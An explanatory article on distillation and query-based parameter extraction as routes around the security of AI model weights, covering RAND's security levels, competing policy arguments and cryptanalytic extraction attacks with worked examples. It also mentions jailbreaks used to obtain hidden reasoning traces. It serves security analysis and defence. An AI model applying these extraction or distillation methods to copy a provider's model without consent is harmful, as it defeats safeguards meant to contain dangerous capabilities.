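# Distillation and query-based extraction as a way around the protection of AI model weights

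## Model weights, query access and distillation

Distillation is the training of one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper models from expensive ones. But anyone who can query a model can also collect its answers and train on them without the owner's consent, which makes distillation a security concern. Frontier AI companies sell access to their models' answers while keeping the weights secret. Under their safety policies, that secrecy is a safeguard that must be strengthened as the models become more dangerous.

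AI developers guard their models' weights most closely. A language model is a large mathematical function that converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with billions of other numbers, called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of everything spent on a model's computing, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas producing a thousand tokens with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a thousand tokens make about 750 English words. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation,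 which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. The owner then cannot monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model.

Weights are also easier to guard than the know-how behind a model because they are a file, and for a frontier model that file is terabytes in size. An owner can count the copies and notice when someone starts to transfer that much data out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

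### What a customer receives

Customers of a closed model have no access to the weights file. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The owner's servers run the model on the text and send back a reply. For each token of the reply, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The servers then draw one token according to those probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat the process.

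The customer receives the sampled tokens but usually not the logits, the architecture or the weights, though RAND lists token likelihoods, or "logprobs", among the things a public API may return. Many newer models also write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text in which they work towards the answer, but most providers now hide it or return only a summary.

A developer can keep a model's weights locked away and still sell access to the model, because customers need only its answers. RAND's suggested interface for public use accepts only text and returns only tokens or logits, and a thousand-token reply comes to a few kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the weights, but how much it matters depends on what a buyer can do with the replies.

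### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The word "distillation" has two senses, which differ in what the student model can learn from. The older and more technical one comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The best predictions came from cumbersome systems, often an ensemble of separately trained models with averaged outputs, which took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted one small model that would behave like the larger system, and were not trying to copy anyone else's model.

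Hinton and colleagues started from the idea that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative. A classifier of handwritten digits will identify a 2 with near certainty, but the tiny probabilities it gives to 3 and 7 differ from one handwritten 2 to the next, and show which ones look a little like a 3 or a 7. An ordinary label ("this is a 2") doesn't contain this information, so they trained the small model to reproduce the large model's whole distribution of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

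Write $q_k$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $k$, and $p_k$ for the student's. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Hinton and colleagues wrote their objective as a cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, which equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. The teacher does not change during training, so minimising one also minimises the other.

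Suppose that a prompt reads "The capital of Australia is", and that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push on the student's logit from the teacher's probabilities | Push from the single answer "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
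| Sydney | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The divergence is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.50)+0.25\ln(0.25/0.30)+0.05\ln(0.05/0.20)$, or about 0.12. Training pushes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, training pushes Melbourne's logit down three times as hard as Sydney's, because the student's probability is 0.15 too high for Melbourne and 0.05 too high for Sydney. With only the word "Canberra" as the target, training pushes Sydney's logit down hardest, although the teacher gives Sydney five times the probability of Melbourne. Both targets teach the student that Canberra is the capital, but only the full distribution teaches it how likely each wrong answer should be.

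When a teacher is nearly certain, the informative probabilities are too small to affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided every logit by a "temperature" $T$ before the softmax. At $T=2$ the teacher's probabilities above become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The student trains at the same temperature and runs at $T=1$ afterwards.

Their experiments show how much information soft targets can carry. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer. After they corrected a single bias term, the small network still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the large network's output probabilities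 for images of other digits. These small image classifiers are very different from a chatbot, but the result shows that a student network can learn more than its training examples are explicitly about.

### Training on the teacher's text

The everyday sense of the word is looser. Nathan Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from his course on how developers refine language models, puts it as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is what people mean when they accuse one company of distilling another's model. The procedure is short: collect prompts, send them to the strong model, save the replies, and fine-tune the student on the pairs. The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to predict a given example answer token by token. For a prompt $s$ and a reply $u$ made of tokens $u_1,\dots,u_J$, the loss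 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log p(u_j\mid s,u_{<j})$$

where $u_{<j}$ stands for the part of the reply before token $j$. The teacher's probabilities have dropped out. The formula needs only the words.

Lambert derives this loss from the older one. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole replies, but the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so there are too many to sum over. Using a single reply from the teacher to represent the whole distribution reduces the sum to the SFT loss. Training on text is therefore a crude way of matching the teacher's distribution, and it moves the student in the same direction.

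Sampled text approximates the teacher's probabilities more closely as one collects more replies. In the example above, a customer who sent the prompt a hundred times would get Canberra about seventy times, Sydney about twenty-five and Melbourne about five, and training a student on all hundred would, on average, adjust it in the same way as training on the probabilities themselves. A text-only API therefore does not completely hide the teacher's probabilities, but learning them takes many queries, and the number soon becomes impractical. Hinton and colleagues give one in a million as a typical size for an informative probability in digit recognition. A token that rare turns up about once in a million draws, and a customer would have to draw that many samples at every position of every reply. In practice, an API that returns only text permits SFT and little else. Lambert says in *How much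 does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that the technical form of distillation is impossible through APIs because they do not expose the right information. That is slightly too strong where an API does return some likelihoods, but even then token-by-token matching requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, and a rival will usually have its own.

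For models that reason before they answer, the valuable part of the text is now the reasoning trace. Lambert writes that once closed APIs stopped returning traces, distillers turned either to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which show the full trace, or to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into revealing what its owner wants hidden. The legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full hidden traces from closed models. He also points out that a strong model can help train a weaker one without any copying of answers, by grading the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that rewards a model for the results of its own attempts.

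In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student model writes the reply and the teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token, so training corrects the errors the student actually makes. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a tokenizer that both models share, which is partly why, as Lambert notes, it does well within a lab's own family of models.

Distilling one's own models is ordinary practice. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic's post accusing three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models, acknowledges that frontier labs routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Lambert thinks good internal distillation from Opus, Anthropic's larger model, was much of the reason the smaller Sonnet was for a time the better of the two. Providers object to distillation by competitors, which their terms of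 service forbid. But Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

### Imitation and recovery of the parameters

A student model that imitates its teacher perfectly still does not have the teacher's weights. Hinton and colleagues noted that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, and proposed thinking of it instead as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Many different sets of weights can produce the same mapping. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes where the weights are stored but not the model's outputs. A student may also have a different architecture and be a tenth of the teacher's size.

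Parameter extraction uses the teacher's replies to work out its actual weights. RAND lists extraction and distillation as separate ways to attack a model. It cites one successful extraction, in which researchers used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. Each matrix is a single layer and a small part of its model. The experts RAND interviewed rated such attacks anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. There was never much doubt that distillation works to some degree, but people disagree about how much it can achieve.

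### Security levels and capability thresholds

RAND's study is best known for its scale of five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, whose terms are now in common use. RAND defined each level by the attacker that a system should withstand, and drew up a list of measures for each with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Example of a measure around the weights | Example of a measure on queries and replies |
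|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption; a log of who had access | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | A secret text ahead of the user's prompt |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying | Limits on queries per account; blocking of queries that look like distillation |
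| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, for instance 5 percent of the weights' size per year | Small random changes to replies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | The same response time for every query |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

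The scale mainly concerns theft of the weights. RAND defined its scope as "theft, copying, or mimicry" and, as the last column shows, considered extraction through query access. But the grades follow the strength of an attacker trying to steal the weights, and nearly all the measures protect the weight file. RAND calls the measures specific to AI models less reliable than the rest, and it excludes misuse of legitimate APIs from the study.

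A rate limit that makes extracting a model's weights slow can still allow enough queries for distillation. RAND estimates that an attacker limited to 100 tokens per second would likely need months to extract all the weights. At the same rate, a single account could collect ten million tokens in about 28 hours, and a hundred accounts could collect ten billion in under twelve days. Lambert gives ten million tokens as the approximate size of Stanford Alpaca, an early training set of model-written answers from 2023, and ten billion as that of OpenThoughts 3, a large reasoning training set from 2025. RAND also warns that unrelated kinds of attack, including distillation, can act as independent paths, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another.

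The levels matter for policy because developers tie them to what a model can do. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability such as real help towards a biological weapon or the automation of AI research, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. These usually include stronger security for the weights, on the reasoning that none of the developer's other precautions apply once someone else has them. The commitments differ between companies and have changed often, but they share the principle that more dangerous models must be secured against more capable thieves.

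*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that consults security staff at the AI labs, applies SL5, the highest security level, to models that pass thresholds the developer chooses. It counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to distill the model, and it puts training and internal use on a network with no outside connection. Its main case is a lab close to automating its own research. Such a lab would earn more from using the model than from selling it, so it can keep the outputs on that network along with the weights.

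The owners of most frontier models sell access to the models' answers, to customers they mostly cannot observe, while promising to secure the weights ever more tightly. The value of that security depends on how much of a model's ability a rival can rebuild from the answers. If a rival can rebuild most of a dangerous ability this way, expensive protection for the weights does little more than delay it. If the answers transfer only part of the ability, or transfer it only to a lab that could nearly have built the model anyway, protecting the weights may still be worth the expense.

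## Three views on whether query access makes weight security moot

Writers on AI disagree about whether it is worth spending heavily to protect a model's weights when the owner sells access to its answers. Some argue that it mostly isn't, because others can reproduce the model's abilities by training on those answers (the mootness argument). Researchers who train models tend to think that distillation helps a rival catch up but gives it much less than the weights would (the catch-up argument). Security specialists tend to see theft and querying as two doors to the same asset, and want owners to guard both (the two-door argument).

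Hardly anyone has set out any of these arguments in full. The premises are scattered across company posts, a government advisory, newsletters and an interview. Several people who supply a premise for one view hold a different view.

### The mootness argument

1. A language model's ability shows in its answers, so anyone who may query the model can collect examples of that ability.
2. A rival that trains on the answers gains powerful capabilities in much less time, and for much less money, than it would need to develop them itself.
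3. The rival's model probably lacks the owner's safeguards, so it is about as dangerous as a stolen copy.
4. The owner cannot close this route while it sells the model, because a distiller's queries look much like a customer's.
5. Security that would keep the most capable states away from the weights is expensive and slows research.
6. An attacker who finds one route blocked will take another that is open and cheap.

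Therefore, for a model on general sale, strong weight security costs a great deal and prevents little.

No security researcher or government body appears to have argued publicly against RAND's higher security levels on the grounds that query access makes weight security moot. The clearest statement of this view comes from an opponent, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he asks what the point of protecting weights is if an attacker can distill the model by sampling from it. He raises the question in order to answer it, and names nobody who thinks protecting weights is pointless.

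The premises have prominent supporters, though. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that competitors can use distillation to get powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and money of independent development, and that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, also warns that malicious actors could copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about China-based companies that distill American models. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies believe these companies acquire capabilities faster and at lower cost this way. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out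 China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

None of these organisations concludes that weight security is useless. All of them want more protection, and they have reasons to stress how much distillation extracts. Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and supports export controls on AI chips. In its post, it argues that rapid Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. But it also says in the same passage that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which weakens the post as evidence that access to a model's answers is enough.

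Brundage grants the two premises about the drawbacks of security and the difficulty of preventing distillation. He thinks it is hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful. He also thinks security mainly slows research. If fewer employees may handle the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company limits what each employee knows, fewer people look at each research problem. When he wrote, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by half would be untenable.

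The premise that distillation is cheap may stop being true. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that distillation works so well because providers heavily subsidise the use of their models, and that it would be unaffordable if selling answers were extremely profitable. Much higher prices would give model owners a defence separate from security.

Two bloggers come closer to concluding that query access makes weight security moot. Iris (2026), in *You Can't Keep a Secret That Answers Questions*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, argues that a model's knowledge is its answers, so every reply to a customer gives some of it away. Iris infers that companies which mainly invest in guarding their weights are "protecting the wrong thing" and should rely on customer feedback, trust and close integration with customers' systems. Iris also concedes that a distilled model will be worse than the original and will have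 to keep catching up as the original changes. This is business advice, and it leaves out misuse, which is why RAND's security levels rise with danger. A company's good reputation with its customers will not stop someone from using a distilled copy to plan a biological attack.

Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, attacks RAND's advice by name. He calls it fine for a corporate strategy document or a company's HR database, but "utterly useless in the real world" for something like frontier weights. His evidence is the history of Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned and licensed to universities under severe restrictions. Researchers copied the source code anyway, and by about 1995 the freely available Linux had become a credible replacement. Muffett expects AI to go the same way and concludes that the winners will be those who publish most widely. His argument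 doesn't depend on distillation and would apply equally to a model that nobody could query. RAND would accept part of his argument, since its study says that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once someone has published it. Muffett and RAND disagree about whether open models will always arrive soon enough to make secrecy pointless, and whether that would be acceptable for a model that helps people make weapons.

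Even with all six premises granted, there is a gap before the conclusion. Anthropic and the agencies compare distillation with building a model independently, whereas the argument needs a comparison with theft. Suppose the stolen weights would be worth $V$ to a rival and a distilled model would be worth a fraction $f$ of that. A rival that is going to distill anyway gains only

$$(1-f)\,V$$

more by stealing the weights, so this is the most that weight security can deny it. If $V$ is a billion dollars and $f$ is 0.95, the difference is 50 million dollars, and a security programme that costs several hundred million looks like a poor investment. If $f$ is 0.4, the difference is 600 million. (These figures are only illustrations.) Cheap distillation therefore isn't enough to make weight security moot. Distillation also has to deliver nearly everything that theft would.

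### The catch-up argument

1. Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others, and it works best for a lab that already has a strong model.
2. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. A rival cannot use another model's attempts in place of its own model's, so it has to pay for the computing itself.
3. Labs with the most computing also benefit from ways of using it more efficiently, and they keep improving their models while others copy the last ones.
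4. A thief who has the weights has the complete model and needs only the computers to run it.

Distillation narrows a rival's gap but does not replace computing power, reinforcement learning or possession of the weights, so weight security still keeps a great deal from the rival.

In Interconnects, Lambert defends the premises about training. He calls the benefits of distillation "jagged". A lab that has no training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot by quickly distilling data from the model that is best at it, but most distillation is routine work such as using a model to clean and refine data the lab already has. Simply adding a strong model's answers to the training data can backfire, and researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher model unexpectedly made the student worse. Lambert concludes that distillation isn't a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities. The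 American agencies, with their phrase "critical core", say nearly the opposite.

DSHR's Blog argues that the accused labs already have a model, so they want only the capabilities it lacks and have no reason to extract all of the model they are querying. This supports the claim that distillation copies only part of a model. But it also weakens the catch-up argument's conclusion, because the missing part may be all that a lab that has nearly caught up needs.

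The premise about reinforcement learning holds because the attempts have to come from the model in training, and Lambert says that producing them takes most of the computing. A teacher model can still help in limited ways. According to Anthropic, some distillers used Claude to grade answers, and others may want it to write the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning requires. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone ran live reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader, because the queries were spread so widely over accounts. The help from tasks Claude has already written is harder to dismiss, since a lab can reuse them as often as it likes.

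*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to estimate the size of the whole effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with a tenth of the computing can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI thinks that better methods don't especially favour the poorer labs, since the richer ones can afford more experiments and can read their rivals' papers too. Training on outputs helps the poorer labs more. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that this makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but probably doesn't close it. Just Security similarly argues that a more efficient way to recreate an existing capability also lets the lab with the most chips build something stronger.

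A variant of the argument treats distillation as a substitute for bought data. The blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) says that American labs pay specialist companies for examples written by software engineers and consultants, and that China has no comparable industry. It argues that independent Chinese labs distill because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies need distillation much less because they can use usage data from the rest of the business. If American companies stopped all distillation tomorrow, it says, the independent labs would be set back temporarily while a data industry grew to meet the demand. The author had recently visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic accused, and may have adopted some of their views.

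Lambert also has an interest in the question. He helped build Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used millions of hours of computing to produce synthetic data (training text written by models). He says any synthetic data from a model one doesn't own is arguably distillation, so strict rules against it would affect developers like him as well as Chinese companies. Epoch AI has no frontier model to sell or defend, and says its opinion rests on pretty limited evidence.

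These writers are discussing competition between companies and barely mention weight security, but Brundage applies similar reasoning to it. He thinks people sometimes overstate the impact of distillation. Even if DeepSeek's R1 model did learn partly from OpenAI's o1, which he hadn't seen anyone demonstrate conclusively, he notes that R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that in some cases distillation won't be enough and an attacker will still want the actual weights, perhaps because the result depends heavily on the base model, the large model before any fine-tuning.

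The catch-up argument is strongest for commercial and strategic competition, where it matters who is ahead. It is weaker for safety, because a rival can do harm without fully catching up. A model that gives real help towards a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is a year behind the best models at everything else. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving for a broad set of abilities, but says the savings can be much bigger for someone who wants only a narrow one. A dangerous ability might well be narrow, in which case $f$ could be low for the model as a whole but close to 1 for the part that the security is meant to protect.

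### The two-door argument

1. The same ability can leave a company through theft of the weights or through the model's answers.
2. Defences against theft do little to stop distillation, and defences against distillation do little to stop theft.
3. Attackers look for whichever route the owner has guarded least.
4. The owner has some control over both. It can lock up the weights, and it can decide who may query the model, how much, and what the replies contain.

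An owner should therefore protect against both weight theft and extraction through queries, in proportion to how dangerous the model is and how much an attacker could gain by each. It should also limit who may query its most dangerous models.

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, explained this reasoning in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He describes security as "roughly a weakest link kind of game", in which the most important thing to improve is whatever the defender protects least. He thinks it broadly reasonable to expect distillation to produce a lower-quality copy, but he warns against overconfidence. A distiller may use as much computing as the original developer and still avoid having to find the training data or work out the methods. Training a student on a teacher's outputs has also sometimes improved on the teacher's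 results. Nevo considers it plausible that distillation will turn out to be a major concern.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting the theft of weights from data centres, treats distillation as a separate problem that "requires an entirely different set of defenses". It recommends adopting those defenses alongside protection of the weights. Owners can limit the amount and quality of information that customers get through normal use. The paper expects large-scale querying to gradually reproduce most of a model's behaviour and reduce its commercial value, even without a break-in.

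Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached the same position from a policy perspective. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it could turn other companies' models into reasoning models by training them on about 800,000 examples from its own. In *DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed*, Clark (2025) concluded that anyone who wants to control AI must control the platforms that serve models, as well as chips and electricity, so that samples of the models' reasoning don't leak. He added that DeepSeek had made this "moot" by publishing R1, because anyone could now download a strong reasoning model and use it as a teacher. The two-door argument therefore holds only while no model of comparable ability has public weights. Once one does, limits on querying other models protect only what those models do better than the public one.

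Anthropic's response to distillation also fits the two-door argument. The company describes software that looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, stricter checks on the account types distillers abuse most, shared intelligence with other companies, and work on making outputs less useful for training. Anthropic and Clark have a commercial interest in such limits, which would also keep out competitors and researchers who mean no harm. Nevo has a different stake, since he helped design the scale whose value is in question.

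People who accept that a model's capabilities can be taken in several ways still disagree about what it means to guard against them "in proportion". RAND has extended its approach beyond weights. Its July 2026 study of developers' know-how lists 44 ways to attack that know-how and proposes a separate set of five levels. Brundage would concentrate on weights, because he suspects that protecting most of the know-how will cost too much. He thinks protecting weights is realistic because the file is huge and almost nobody needs to handle it directly, so engineers can limit how fast data leaves a data centre while ordinary queries and replies still go through. These limits do much less to protect the model's answers, which owners have to send out to make money. If owners spend where it buys the most protection, they may end up with very secure weights and a query route almost as open as before.

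That possibility is the main difficulty for the two-door argument. If an attacker always takes the least guarded route and the owner can do little about queries, then additional spending on the weights is wasted, as the mootness argument claims. A defender of the two-door argument could show that owners can restrict the query route, for instance by refusing to sell the strongest models. They could also borrow the catch-up argument's claim that the two routes give away different things, so that closing one is worthwhile even while the other stays open. RAND's warning that unrelated kinds of attack act as independent paths supports guarding each path, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each.

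### Questions that divide the views

The three arguments share most of their facts and part on nine questions.

1. **Can a rival recover the weights themselves by querying the model?** If someone could do this cheaply for a whole frontier model, the complete model would no longer be something that only a thief can get. In 2024 Nevo knew of no such case, but he pointed out that people who had managed it for gain would have little reason to publish.

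2. **How much ability does a student gain from a teacher's text?** The mootness argument needs nearly all of it to pass, at least for the dangerous abilities. The catch-up argument needs a substantial part to stay behind even when the student is large and already good.

3. **What did distillation contribute to the models of the companies accused of it?** Lambert and the American agencies disagree most directly here. The number of queries is only a rough guide, because a lab can waste a large set of answers or make very good use of a small one.

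4. **Can a lab that distills overtake the model it copies?** Interconnected holds that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, and suggests that letting rivals distill a little might even keep them behind. Lambert thinks overtaking is unlikely but possible, and points to Sonnet's spell ahead of Opus.

5. **What do stolen weights give that distillation cannot?** A distiller can run its own model free of the owner's monitoring, just as a thief can, so the advantage of theft must lie in completeness, speed or the freedom to modify the original.

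6. **What does each route cost?** A state that can already break into well-defended networks may find theft cheaper than distillation. A company with no such skills may find that distillation is the only route it can afford.

7. **Can an owner make its answers harder to learn from without making them worse for customers?** Anthropic says that it is working on this, and Brundage doubts that it is easy. The more an owner can achieve here, the stronger the case for guarding both doors.

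8. **Can an owner control who queries its strongest models?** Epoch AI notes that the leading labs could keep these for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it harder for others to keep up by distilling. Lambert predicted in February 2026 that no leading lab would soon give up selling access through an API.

9. **Should the security that a capability threshold requires depend on whether the model is on sale?** Someone convinced by the mootness argument would relax the requirement for models that anyone can query. The catch-up argument gives no reason to change it, while the two-door argument implies adding requirements for query access at the same threshold.

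## Recovering a model's parameters by querying it

A customer can work out every weight of a very simple model from a few dozen replies. Researchers can now extract some small neural networks almost completely, but only under conditions that no commercial chatbot offers. For a large language model, the most they have reported recovering is the width and one layer, and this required an API that returned more than plain text. If near-complete extraction worked on a frontier model, the argument that protecting weights is moot would need little further support.

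### Models with a single layer

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML that trained small classifiers on data customers uploaded. Some of the services let customers charge other people for predictions. With each answer, such as "this email is spam", the services returned a precise probability, and an attacker could use these probabilities to find the model's weights.

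The simplest case is logistic regression. The model takes $d$ numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The attacker can reverse the squeezing, because if the model returns the probability $p$, then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals $w\cdot x+\beta$. The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the logarithm, so each reply gives a linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights and the unknown bias. With $d+1$ such equations, none of which follows from the others, the attacker can solve for the weights and the bias.

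Take $d=2$, and let the secret weights be 2 and −1 and the secret bias 0.5. Three queries are enough.

| Query $(x_1,x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta=0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1+\beta=2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2+\beta=-0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the same three queries would give only approximate weights, about 1.95 and −0.98.

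Tramèr and colleagues trained models on public data sets to stand in for a victim's models. They extracted the logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of unknown parameters, so it does not grow with the size of the training set.

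Neural networks were harder even at this scale. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units had 2,225 unknowns, and the equations were no longer linear, so a solver could reach a wrong solution. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. When the service returned only labels, without probabilities, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

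### Small neural networks

Deeper networks apply a non-linear function between their layers. Most extraction research concerns the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the input to some unit crosses zero. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the weights from these creases by adapting a codebreaking method in which an analyst makes small changes to a cipher's input and observes the output.

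Suppose that the attacker has found a point $X$ on a crease that belongs to a unit in the first layer with weights $a$. The attacker takes a small step of size $\epsilon$ forwards and backwards along some direction $\Delta$ and compares the outputs:

$$\frac{f(X+\epsilon\Delta)+f(X-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(X)}{\epsilon}=g\,|a\cdot\Delta|$$

Here $g$ is an unknown constant that depends on the later layers. On a flat piece, the left side would be zero. For example, the network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2-1)$ has a single unit, and the point (1, 1) lies on its crease. A step along $x_1$ gives 6 and a step along $x_2$ gives 3, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. A step along both at once gives 3. It would have given 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs, and the unit's weights are a positive multiple of either (2, −1) or (−2, 1).

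The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. The sign does matter, and the attacker needs a separate procedure to find it. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs, treat the second layer as the new first one, and repeat the process.

This method worked on a 100,000-parameter network trained to read handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. But the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units. Later work found the signs faster and reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that this result assumed the attacker already knew the sizes of the weights, which they say nobody could recover reliably beyond the third layer in practice.

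They traced the failure to two main causes. In deeper layers the attacker often has fewer independent equations than unknowns, and creases from a later layer can look as if they belong to the one under attack. With fixes for both, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from start to finish. For a network trained on small colour photographs, the copy's outputs were within 0.04 percent of the original's on 73 percent of the input space. That network has only about 25,000 parameters, yet the attack took more than 900 million queries and nearly 20 hours. When they doubled the width to 16 units, errors in the earlier layers built up and the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

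The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout, can submit any input, and sees the raw output, which the owner computes in 64-bit arithmetic. Researchers relaxed two of these assumptions in 2026. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover the number and width of the layers along with the weights. They try one unit for a layer, then two, and so on, running part of the attack each time. In one test, the error in fitting a layer of ten units stayed above 0.0002 for every guess below ten and fell to less than a trillionth at ten. The largest network in their main results has about 55,000 parameters and took roughly eight million queries to extract with the faster of their two methods. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes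 an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels, tested on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units.

The need for precise arithmetic has been harder to remove. The attacker subtracts outputs that are almost equal, and coarse rounding erases the difference. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the fast attacks typically need 64-bit calculation and relatively small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the 16-bit image models it examines. It also describes a recent extension to networks that are not fully connected, but this relies on electromagnetic readings from the hardware, so the attacker needs much more than query access.

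### The last layer of a language model

Language models differ from these networks in almost every respect that the attacks rely on. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list the obstacles in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Customers send tokens, so they cannot change the input by a tiny amount. The models use activation functions other than ReLU and contain components that the existing attacks could not handle, such as attention, which lets each token draw on the others. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network previously extracted, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

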